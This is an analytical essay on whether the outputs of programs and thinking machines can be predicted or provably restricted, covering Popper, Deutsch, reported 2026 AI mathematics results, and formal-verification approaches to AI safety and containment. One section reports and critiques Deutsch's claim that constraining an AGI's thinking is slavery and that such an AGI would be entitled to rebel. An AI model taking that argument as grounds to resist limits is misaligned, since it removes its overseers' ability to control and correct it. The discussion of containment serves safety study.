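1. What the machine prints at ten may depend on everything it does between nine and ten, including its work on this question.
2. The machine calculates its later states one at a time, each from the one before.
3. Calculating a state takes the machine at least one step of its own work. By the time it has calculated its state k steps after nine o'clock, at least k steps have passed.
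4. The machine therefore can't reach its ten o'clock state before ten, when its answer is no longer a prediction.

A faster machine could predict the slower one's results in time, but it could not predict its own in time. Popper extended this conclusion to societies of interacting predictors. If one laboratory predicts another's discoveries and tells it about them, the two form a larger system, which still cannot predict its own results in time.

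The argument is weak because it assumes that the machine must go through every state in turn. A machine programmed to print the date at ten o'clock every morning can predict at nine that it will do so, without tracing the states in between. So the argument can show at most that no machine can predict all of its own results in advance. Pérez-Acle's theorem about always-correct checkers and time limits is a rigorous result of this kind.

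Popper also argued that a machine cannot store a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include the part of the machine that holds it, and so on. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem, because after a year of writing his life story he has only reached his first day. The problem is less serious for programs than it looks, since a program can reproduce its own text, as the self-referring program q does. It is much harder for a program to keep a complete record of its changing memory.

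Another of Popper's 1950 arguments used Gödel's theorem. He argued that the machine cannot predict whether, at some later time, it will be able to answer a question about the consistency of all the information it has then. One reply is that the machine's makers could have it respond to mathematical questions with an error message, which it could easily predict.

In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith accepted Popper's case against Laplace and highlighted an argument about measurement. Nobody knows the present state of the world exactly, and a vanishingly small initial error can make an indefinitely large difference to the result. We therefore can't say in general how accurately we must know the present to predict the future with a given accuracy. This argument doesn't apply to an idealised digital computer, because its owners can copy its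 state exactly.

### Predicting an invention by describing it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of Popper's argument that doesn't involve a machine. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to explain a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense.

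The example works because the forecaster describes the invention itself. He could have predicted, without inventing anything, that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire mentions a real case from the beginning of the twentieth century, when some people predicted what television would do without understanding how to make a television set.

Predicting that someone will solve a problem is therefore different from predicting the solution. A mathematician can bet that someone will settle Goldbach's conjecture by 2100 without knowing whether it is true.

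People can sometimes predict the content of new knowledge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards solid bodies, and that Eddington's experiments confirmed this in 1919. Einstein had predicted the result, but it still added to knowledge because his theory might have been wrong. So present theories can predict future observations. Popper's claim is far more plausible for new theories, which in his view go beyond existing knowledge and require a leap of imagination.

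MacIntyre's argument applies only to ideas that nobody, including the forecaster, has had. A forecaster who proves a theorem today may correctly predict that a rival will prove it in four years, but the rival's proof will not be a discovery new to the world. Likewise, a teacher may predict that a clever pupil will work out Pythagoras's theorem from a few drawings. The teacher can describe the idea exactly, even though it is new to the pupil and therefore creative in Boden's personal sense.

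### The paradox of predictability

Prediction can also fail when there is nothing to discover. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box is deterministic and easy to build, but nobody who has to feed it their prediction can predict it correctly. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

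Write P for the prediction and A for the box's action, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The box is built so that

A = 1 − P,

while a correct prediction requires P = A. Together these give P = 1 − P, so P would have to be ½, but it can only be 0 or 1. More information or a faster computer doesn't help. The predictor may know exactly how the box works, and even know that the prediction it is about to give will be wrong.

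Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a prediction can fail even if the predictor keeps it secret. He imagined a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option he chooses. This person knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything it implies before he must choose. If the information implied that he would pick a certain option, he would pick another, so the prediction would be false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply no prediction.

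Scriven thought that such a choice could still have a cause, and that an observer might explain it completely afterwards, although nobody could have predicted it. He also thought that no particular choice is unpredictable for ever, because new knowledge about a person allows new predictions. But once the person has the same knowledge, some of his choices are unpredictable again. Scriven compared this with Gödel's theorem, which shows that every strengthened formal system of the relevant type still leaves some formula unproved. He inferred that psychologists will never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do.

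In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor has to follow the chooser's reasoning and the chooser has to follow the predictor's, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Let p and c be the number of steps that the predictor and the chooser have time for. If following someone's calculation always takes more steps than the calculation itself, the predictor needs p > c and the chooser needs c > p, which can't both be true. Scriven had assumed without argument that both could have enough time.

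Ismael's box avoids this problem because it receives the prediction and doesn't have to calculate it. However, it works only against a predictor who reveals the prediction, so the result is narrower than the one Scriven wanted.

The British scientist Donald MacKay developed a version of the argument that concerns belief. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a woman's brain what she is about to decide. If she believed the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state from which the scientist derived it. The prediction may be correct as long as she doesn't hear it, but she would not necessarily be right to believe it. Scriven said that Popper's argument concerned the limits of computers, MacKay's concerned limits on belief, and his own concerned limits on inference.

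### Predictors outside the system

An observer can easily predict what Ismael's box will do if she doesn't tell it her prediction. When she hears someone else tell the box "green", she writes down "red". The paradox limits only people whose predictions affect the thing they are predicting.

Scriven replied that his chooser might want to prove the second observer wrong too, and could do so if he knew what she knew. But he admitted that the number of predictors the chooser can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of options he has. If he has two options and two observers make opposite predictions, one of them must be right.

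Even a public prediction can come true. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an election forecast that allows for its own effect on the voters. Let f(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate will receive if the pollster predicts a share p. The pollster needs a value of p for which

f(p) = p.

If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no breaks, at least one such value exists. The graph starts on or above the line where the two shares are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet that line.

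Scriven answered that f may have a break at 50 per cent, where the forecast winner changes. For example, a candidate might get 48 per cent if the pollster predicts that she will win, because some supporters then feel free to vote for someone else, and 52 per cent otherwise. In that case, no published forecast of her share can be correct. Scriven also pointed out that Simon's pollster has information that the voters lack, and that a single rich voter who obtained it could spoil the forecast.

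Ismael argues that nobody inside a deterministic world can have enough information to be certain of a prediction. Even a list of every event so far doesn't settle what will happen next unless people also know that the list is complete, because something missing from it might interfere. They can't learn this by collecting more facts. Relativity makes prediction harder still, because nothing travels faster than light, so something too far away to have affected the predictor when she made her forecast may still affect the event she predicted. Maynard Smith reached a similar conclusion more simply, arguing that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the information needed to predict it.

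These limits matter less for a program on an isolated computer. To predict its output, an engineer with an exact copy of the program and its inputs needs to assume only that the computer works as designed and that nothing outside interferes. She doesn't need to know the state of the universe.

Izolda Takács defends a much stronger claim, that no omniscient predictor can exist even outside the physical world. A device like Ismael's box is not enough to establish this, because it can contradict only a prediction that reaches it, and an observer outside the world might never communicate with it.

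An outside predictor could foresee the content of a creative program's ideas by running a copy on a faster computer with the same inputs. By MacIntyre's reasoning, this would be an early discovery rather than a prediction, since the copy would have the ideas first. The difference may not matter to someone worried about what the original will do, because she can read the copy's output before the original produces it.

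### Critics and defenders

Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, called Popper's argument inconclusive. He agreed that the growth of knowledge has strongly influenced history, but objected that history also conditions the growth of knowledge. He has a point, since someone who understands what a society needs and funds may be able to predict which problems its scientists will work on. But such a prediction, like the forecast of television, doesn't provide the content of any new theory.

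The philosopher Peter Urbach continued the criticism in 1978 with the article *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* Mises Wire also disputes how much Popper's argument would prove if it were sound. Even if nobody can foresee every important development, somebody might be able to foresee some, perhaps including the end of capitalism. Popper's natural reply would be that a future discovery might rescue capitalism. The Marxist would then have to show that no possible discovery could do so, but the reply doesn't prove that this is impossible to show.

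McDonough defends Popper against Marx, and adds an example that resembles the paradox of predictability. When Marx published his account of the faults in capitalism, capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. Marx did not account for the effects of publishing his theory. The example explains well how a historical forecast can defeat itself, but historians would have to judge whether it explains why Marx's predictions failed.

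McDonough thinks Popper's argument fails against Oswald Spengler, who predicted the decline of the West. Spengler claimed to know history's direction by intuition, but step 2 concerns only rational and scientific methods. The objection is logically correct, but it gives no reason to trust Spengler's intuition.

McDonough also traces step 2 to Popper's belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, too irregular for long-range prediction. Popper did believe this, but his argument about self-prediction doesn't depend on that belief, because the argument applies even to a machine that works exactly like a clock.

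A defence from 2004 answers some of the critics but finds that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of historicism. One possible reason is that the argument's first step is a general claim about what drives history, and its conclusion about the future follows only if knowledge keeps growing and influencing events. If people stopped making discoveries, the argument would still be valid, but it would give no reason to think history unpredictable.

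### Forecasting an idea and ruling one out

Someone can claim that a system will never produce X without knowing what it will produce instead. Scriven accepts that although nobody can predict which option his chooser will pick, anyone can predict that he will pick one of the options he has. Similarly, if Ismael's box has no blue light, it will never flash blue, whatever anyone tells it.

Popper's account of science relies on claims of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every genuine scientific theory prohibits something. If the law of conservation of energy is true, for example, no inventor will ever build a perpetual motion machine, however original her ideas are. Popper also held that no amount of evidence can verify such a law, so this exclusion is only as secure as the law itself, much as a guarantee depends on its assumptions.

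MacIntyre's wheel example raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to rule out ideas one by one. Someone has to describe an idea to put it on a list of forbidden ideas, so the list can't include an idea that nobody has had. Before anyone thought of the wheel, a Stone Age council could not have banned it by name, but it could have banned every way of moving a load except carrying and dragging, which would have covered the wheel.

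A proof that a program prints only even numbers likewise rules out infinitely many outputs that nobody has written down. But the proof relies on an exact specification, and MacIntyre's argument doesn't show whether anyone could write one for dangerous ideas.

Popper and MacIntyre therefore show that no predictor can work out all its own results in advance and that nobody can describe an idea before anyone has had it. Neither limit prevents people from forecasting that someone will solve a problem, or from proving that a particular program will never produce a particular output. Anyone who thinks such a proof is impossible for a program that creates explanations needs a further argument about what thinking involves.

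## Deutsch's argument that a thinking program can have no provably excluded ideas

Deutsch's essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* contains an argument about what thinking involves. He doesn't set it out step by step, but one way to reconstruct it is this:

1. To think is to create explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses.
2. A thinker's goals are guesses too, and it can revise any of them as it goes along.
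3. A thinker therefore has no fixed goal that could close off part of the space of ideas, so every idea must be open to it.
4. Therefore nobody can prove, from a thinking program's initial state, that it will never think a given idea. The only way to find out is to run it.

Deutsch supports the first step with an example about imitation. Someone who learns to make fire by watching another person has to guess the purpose of each action, such as cutting a groove in wood. Bayesian updating, which adjusts confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, can be used to choose between existing guesses but not to create a new one. For the second step, he compares an AGI with a chess engine. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move, or invent a different game. Engines can't do this because their designers made them strong by excluding such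 options.

The fourth step overstates what running a program can establish, since a finite run can't rule out the program having a particular thought later. This error doesn't undermine the argument, which depends much more on the third step.

### Universal explainers

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls people universal explainers, beings that can in principle create and understand any explanation. His reason, which he gave to the podcaster Patel in the interview *David Deutsch*, is that the brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply more of both. If someone lacked a part of the brain needed for mathematical insight, an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would replace it. Deutsch therefore rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees, that extraterrestrials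 might understand things humans never could.

He also argues that explanations can reach ideas that evolution can't. Evolution proceeds by small changes, and every intermediate animal must survive. An engineer can propose a new tailplane in one sentence, even if an aircraft halfway between the old design and the new one would crash. Deutsch said in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview by the investor Naval Ravikant, that being universal means "We can get to any idea".

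The argument about the brain establishes less than this. A laptop is a universal computer, but it will not play chess while it runs only a calculator program. If the brain is universal, then for any idea there is some program that would give the brain that idea, but a person's brain may not be running that program. The tailplane example shows that explanations can cross gaps that evolution cannot, but not that they can cross every gap. The claim that people are universal explainers is therefore a conjecture. An explanation that no human could understand would refute it, though humans would have trouble recognising one.

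Patel objected that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans fall in the lowest band of a literacy survey and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether the theory fails if these people could not learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they differ from physicists in their software, meaning what they have learned and what their culture values. He said they could learn quantum computing, but might first have to learn a lot about the culture it came from. This answer saves the theory by relying heavily on the claim being about what people can learn in principle.

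### Whether openness is a discovery or a definition

Deutsch writes that to an AGI "the whole space of ideas must be open", and that it "should not be knowable in advance" which ideas the program can never contemplate. These phrases read more like design requirements than findings about minds. If an engineer built a program that seemed to think and proved that it would never have a certain idea, Deutsch could reply that the program was not an AGI. The third step would then be true by definition, and whether anything, including people, meets that definition would still be an open question.

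Deutsch would deny that he is offering a definition, since he told Naval in *The Deutsch Files I* that creativity, knowledge and explanation are "fundamentally impossible to define". He argued that a definition would let someone set up a formal system, and that a program meeting the definition could never produce anything outside that system. For example, he said, a program that knew arithmetic only through the standard Peano axioms could never produce Gödel's theorem.

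The example is wrong as stated, because Peano's axioms can prove a formal version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The usual proof of his second theorem relies on this. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency. Deutsch may mean that no such program would have had Gödel's idea of turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers. That is more plausible, but it is a claim about invention and doesn't follow from the limits of the axioms. Defining a kind of thing also doesn't always limit what it can do. For example, "universal computer" has an exact definition, and any machine that meets it can run every program.

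If thinking has no definition, the fourth step can't be a theorem. Deutsch accepted the general point in a 2024 interview with Naval and Brett Hall. Hall mentioned a journalist who had quoted Deutsch as saying that Popper proved AI can't be superintelligent. Deutsch denied having said so, and told them that nothing about AGI can be proved without a theory of AGI, so such questions call for argument rather than proof. By that standard, nobody has proved that an AGI's ideas are impossible to exclude, though a proof might become possible if someone finds such a theory.

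Some proofs about a thinking program might not need a theory of how the program thinks. Deutsch guesses that an AGI could run on his present computer if he knew how to write it. Its code would then be as exact as any other program's, and an engineer might prove, without knowing which instructions do the thinking, that it never writes to a certain part of the disk. To prove that it never thinks of X, she would need a rule for telling from the contents of memory whether it is having that idea, and nobody has such a rule for brains or programs. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon guarantee what a program will never think, but it doesn't extend to printed words or the movements of a robot arm, which are much easier to specify.

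### Being able to reach an idea and reaching it

Suppose that every idea really is open to a certain deterministic program. Given its starting state and everything that will happen to it, the program either thinks of X at some point or never does. So "open" has to mean that some course of experience would lead the program to the idea. Write T(e, X) for "the program thinks of X if it has experience e". Openness is then the claim that

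for every idea X there is an experience e such that T(e, X).

If this is true, nobody can soundly prove that the program will never think of X no matter what happens to it, because some experience would lead it to X. Often that experience is ordinary, such as someone explaining X to the program in a way it understands. This version of Deutsch's argument is valid. But an engineer may want a guarantee only about the experiences the program will actually have, for example during ten years in one laboratory. Openness doesn't settle whether any of those experiences would lead the program to X, or whether anyone could prove that none would.

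Deutsch gives a good example of the difference between what a person can learn and what he will learn. He told Patel that nothing in Brett Hall's brain prevents him from learning Mandarin, but that Hall will never speak it because "he's never going to want it enough". He added that circumstances could change this, as they did for some of his own relatives, who quickly learned new languages when they had to emigrate. This is a forecast about a universal explainer, based on what Deutsch knew of Hall's wishes, and not a guarantee. If it is correct, Hall will never speak Mandarin even though he could learn it.

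Deutsch applies the same point to prehistory. He believes that our ancestors could think, but that for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures trained children to dread anything new, so in a typical generation nobody invented anything. This account is speculative, but if it is right, minds capable of having any idea had hardly any new ones for most of our species' history.

Openness to ideas is also compatible with stable values. A crime novelist can contemplate murder without wanting to commit it. On Deutsch's theory, a thinker has to consider bad ideas to criticise them, so a mind that could not contemplate murder would have trouble explaining why it is wrong. His discussion of the danger from AGIs relies on their dispositions and limited means rather than on knowing what they might think. He says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", but sees no reason to expect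 that those raised among decent people would generally become enemies of civilisation. An AGI that wanted to copy itself would have to share its computer with the copy or pay for another one, and a court could fine a criminal AGI.

### A program that lists every text

A very simple program can print every string made from the 26 letters and the space, starting with the shortest and going through each length in alphabetical order. It will eventually print every idea that anyone could write down in English, including every poison recipe and every proof, with the numbers and symbols spelled out. The program has no goal that rules out any text, yet nobody would call it creative.

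Deutsch makes a similar observation about Darwin. *On the Origin of Species* exists somewhere among all possible books of its length, but Darwin didn't find it by going through them, and nobody could. There are 27^n strings of n characters. A program that had printed a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would by now have finished only the strings of up to 24 characters, the length of the title "on the origin of species".

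The listing program is a counterexample to the inference from the third step to the fourth. Every text is open to it, but its output is completely predictable. Anyone can calculate a given text's position in the list, and so prove that the program will not print it before a certain step.

A defender of Deutsch can correctly reply that a string of letters is not an idea, and that the program neither understands nor criticises anything it prints. Deutsch does require that an AGI choose its ideas by its own methods and criteria. But he then has to show that choosing makes proof impossible, even though choosing also narrows the range of ideas. Naval remarked that people seem to rule out large parts of the space of possible guesses immediately. Deutsch doesn't explain why nobody could prove anything about which parts a given thinker rules out.

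Critics who discussed Deutsch's views online went further and said that creativity is just search, guided by experience of similar problems. Some of them cite Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit the data. It resembles the listing program with a critic attached. The full method is not computable, and practical versions are slow. Others answered that calling creativity a search is true but unhelpful, since one could equally call sculpture a search through arrangements of atoms. Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search "in the broadest sense", but one without a predetermined objective. The critics may be too optimistic about how soon engineers will find a good enough search method. Even so, some searches have provable limits, so creativity might have them too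 if it is a search.

### The missing premise

The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out general tests, and the self-referring program q shows that every sound checker misses some safe program. To get from these theorems to Deutsch's conclusion, someone would have to add a premise about creative programs taken one at a time:

*If a creative program never thinks of X, then no proof from acceptable assumptions shows this.*

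The premise is almost the same as the conclusion, so it needs its own argument. One possible argument relies on a thinker's ability to work through any computation. Someone could ask an AGI to follow the steps of a machine M in its head and to think of X if M stops. If the AGI always complied and otherwise never thought of X, a general procedure for telling which requests lead it to X would solve the halting problem. But Deutsch insists that an AGI can disobey, so it might refuse. Even if the AGI were obedient, there might be a proof that one known series of inputs never leads it to X.

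A more promising idea is that a thinker can revise all its own rules, so any regularity a proof depended on might later disappear. This works only if a creative program has no relevant feature that stays the same whatever it thinks. But a program that rewrites itself still runs on a machine with fixed rules. If the machine has one gigabyte of memory and no external storage, it will never hold a particular two-gigabyte text in full. Deutsch accepts that limits of speed and memory still apply, and nobody worries about an idea merely because it is too long. However, he also holds that all thinkers create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism, and this is itself a permanent feature. He has not shown that none of a thinking program's fixed features could exclude an idea people care about. Nobody has shown that one could, either, because nobody has a program that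 Deutsch would accept as a thinker.

Deutsch's argument would also fail to cover every creative system if creativity came in degrees, because it gives no reason to think that the limits of a creative system with a limited range couldn't be proved. Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, and asked whether this was a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought not, on the grounds that animals follow sophisticated inborn programs, which would lead the next animal to do the same in the same circumstances. But he assumes that an AGI is deterministic, so the same would be true of two copies of an AGI. He needs a different reason to deny that the cat is creative, perhaps that it can't tell a story or explain what it is doing.

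### The claim that shackling a mind is slavery

Deutsch believes that closing off part of an AGI's mind would be wrong. The summary of a talk he gave, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the sentence "Trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery." He reasons that anything that thinks is a person, and that people have rights. In the 2019 essay he compares creating an AGI that can't help playing chess to raising a child who lacks the mental capacity to choose his own path, and says that such a being would be entitled to rebel. He later told Naval that an AGI would also be a slave if it didn't own the computer it runs on.

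This moral claim fits badly with the fourth step of his argument. An AGI that can't help playing chess would be a thinker with some ideas closed to it. Deutsch condemns anyone who would make one, which makes little sense if nobody could. He could reply that the program would no longer be a thinker, much as he says that static cultures in effect reduced adults to AIs, but then it is unclear who would be enslaved. He predicts that some shackled AGIs would eventually rebel, but this is a forecast about oppressed minds, and he offers no proof of it.

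Deutsch's claim also applies only to programs that are people, and he says that giving a present-day AI humiliating tasks does it no harm. The claim does not cover every limit on a person either. Laws restrict what people do without enslaving them, and Deutsch accepts fines for AGIs. He also believes that limits on thought make a mind less creative, but that is a separate, empirical question.

### Whether present AI systems are creative

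In *Creative Blocks*, an earlier essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch argued that programmers can't specify the ability to create explanations the way they specify everything else. They can test a temperature converter against a table of correct answers, but they can't list the acceptable new explanations of dark matter, because anyone who could write the list would already have created the explanations. One critic replied that a program doesn't need a list because it could check its own proposals against the astronomical data. This reply is weak for physics, where many bad explanations fit the data, but good for mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before.

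Deutsch chose mathematics for his own test. He told Naval that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, was not creative and did mathematics like a student who practises for exams without understanding the subject. Surprising output didn't impress him. When he asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates with the young Plato, and described Plato as a wrestler, it drew Plato bare-chested and didn't add clothes however he instructed it. He said of such systems, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", and predicted that they would not prove it "or anything like it". The conjecture, also called the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

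On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another of the seven. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI system proved that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which the smooth flow breaks down. The question had been open for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine called the result massive but "not without controversy" in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

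The result is probably right, but mathematicians have not finished checking the proof. OpenAI published it both as a paper and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the proof the day after its release.

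Credit for the proof is also disputed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that the mathematicians on the other side of the dispute had published their own Lean proofs. The Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that one academic, who was working with a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. If he were right, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the machine was creative.

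Later results are harder to explain entirely by borrowing. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, that solve or make progress on hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the published results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that one result, an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of it, would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions.

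On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. The Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. The proof adds little to the evidence until outsiders can read it.

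If the Navier–Stokes proof is correct and the system found it independently, Deutsch's forecast was wrong, because a Millennium Prize Problem is surely something like the Riemann hypothesis. The system would also count as creative in the broad sense of producing ideas its makers did not put in.

Deutsch has since described a more demanding test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed, before the 2026 results, that this would be convincing. In an interview with The Spectator Australia, he said that AGI was nowhere near and that existing large language models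 were "not the way to achieve it".

The mathematics results meet only part of this later test. OpenAI chose the problems, and says it applied its model to the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It is also unclear how much the proofs explain. The Hindustan Times describes many of the AI laboratories' recent papers as almost impenetrable to human minds, and a proof can show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. The papers may become clearer as mathematicians study them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group has urged AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing power. The prompts would help outsiders judge how much of the thinking came from people.

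By Deutsch's later standard, nobody has shown that present systems think. If they don't, his argument about excluded ideas doesn't apply to them, and he would class them with ordinary programs that are hard to predict without running them. A claim that such a system can't be proved safe then needs a different reason, such as its size or the lack of a specification. The mathematics results are also evidence against the idea that new knowledge requires a mind free to choose its own goals, because the system can produce a proof that nobody foresaw even when people set the problem and a computer can check the answer.

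## The case that chosen programs can be proved safe

The theorems about general tests concern a checker that must work for any program. Engineers rarely need one, because they choose which program to build and can reject any design they can't prove safe. If one design is both useful and provably safe, it hardly matters to them that many other programs can't be checked.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

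Popular summaries presented Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem as showing that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, replies with a comparison to mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

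CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is probably true of most commercial software, but less true of research software. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long, and a system that looks for new mathematics will often run searches whose results nobody can predict.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing one calculation over another. The answer is sound, but harder to carry out than it seems, because an AI that writes software has to run new programs to test them, and its makers would need a way to allow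 only the safe ones.

CSER accepts that a program can be too complex to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Its reply shows that computability theory does not rule out a creative program that can be proved safe, but someone still has to write the program and find the proof.

### Building from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose that engineers build systems from components that provably have the desired property, combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so engineers don't need a general test for finished systems. For example, if every component outputs an even number and the only way to combine components is to add their outputs, every combination outputs an even number. The method can produce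 infinitely many safe systems. It is harder to apply to harm, because harmless things can be harmful in combination, as when two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic, so it always finishes. Suppose its input is always L bits long and a judge function J(i, o) returns "true" when the output o is acceptable for the input i. An engineer can then determine whether the network is safe by checking all 2^L inputs. For a 100-character message at eight bits per character, there are 2^800 possible inputs, far too many to check.

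An easier option is to run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a stock output it accepts. The combined system provably never emits anything the judge rejects, and the proof assumes nothing about the network except that it halts. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs a confidence score for whether a picture shows a cat. If a final step forces the score to lie between 0 and 1, no picture can produce a score of 3.

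The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. There must also be an acceptable stock output for every input. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but doing nothing is not an acceptable output for a car on a motorway.

Loops cause further trouble. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends it, so its operators cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, adds an outer loop that may have no limit. The judge checks outputs only one at a time, but a series of acceptable outputs may add up to an unacceptable result. In an earlier preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set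 number of steps. They stress that this only makes the system's safety decidable and doesn't guarantee it.

Even decidability requires a limit on the size of the input. A program could take one even number above 2, check whether it is the sum of two primes, and print X if it isn't. This program stops on every input, but nobody knows whether any input makes it print X, because the answer would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open.

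Some programming languages can express only programs that stop. The simplest way to achieve this is to permit a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. However, no such language can express every program that stops. If the language's programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, another program can take a number n, run program n on the input n, and add one to the result. This program always stops, but its result on each input n differs from program n's, so it isn't in the language. Programmers can often tolerate this, since they can usually set a generous limit on the number of repetitions.

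### Software that comes with a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the microkernel seL4 as an example of formal verification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with the machine. People wrote seL4 together with formal proofs of its properties.

A creative program can run on top of a kernel that isn't itself creative. If the kernel's specification states which parts of memory each program can reach, a proof that the kernel enforces those limits applies whatever ideas the program produces.

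The proof assumes that the hardware works as described. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Formal verification also requires a lot of labour. Tegmark and Omohundro say that seL4 took "gargantuan effort", and the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says that formal verification is rare in production systems because it requires so much expert labour.

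Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, divides this work differently. The supplier has to find a proof that the program meets the recipient's rules, and sends the proof with the program. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Early proofs covered modest properties such as type safety, which prevents a program from treating one kind of data as another. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or understand how the supplier came up with the program, so the supplier could be a creative machine.

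Linux uses a related method for eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to its kernel. The supplier sends no proof, so a verifier in the kernel has to check whether the program is safe. Pérez-Acle describes it as admitting only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, which include some safe ones. Because many different programs do the same job, a programmer may be able to rewrite a rejected safe program in a form that passes.

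### Admitting what is required and nothing forbidden

Pérez-Acle's theorem on admission sets out what a gatekeeper of this kind can achieve. Let P be the set of safe programs, and let O be the safe programs that the gatekeeper has an obligation to admit, such as those a business needs. The gatekeeper has to admit a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that A contains everything in O and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting for ever, a confirmable set is enough.

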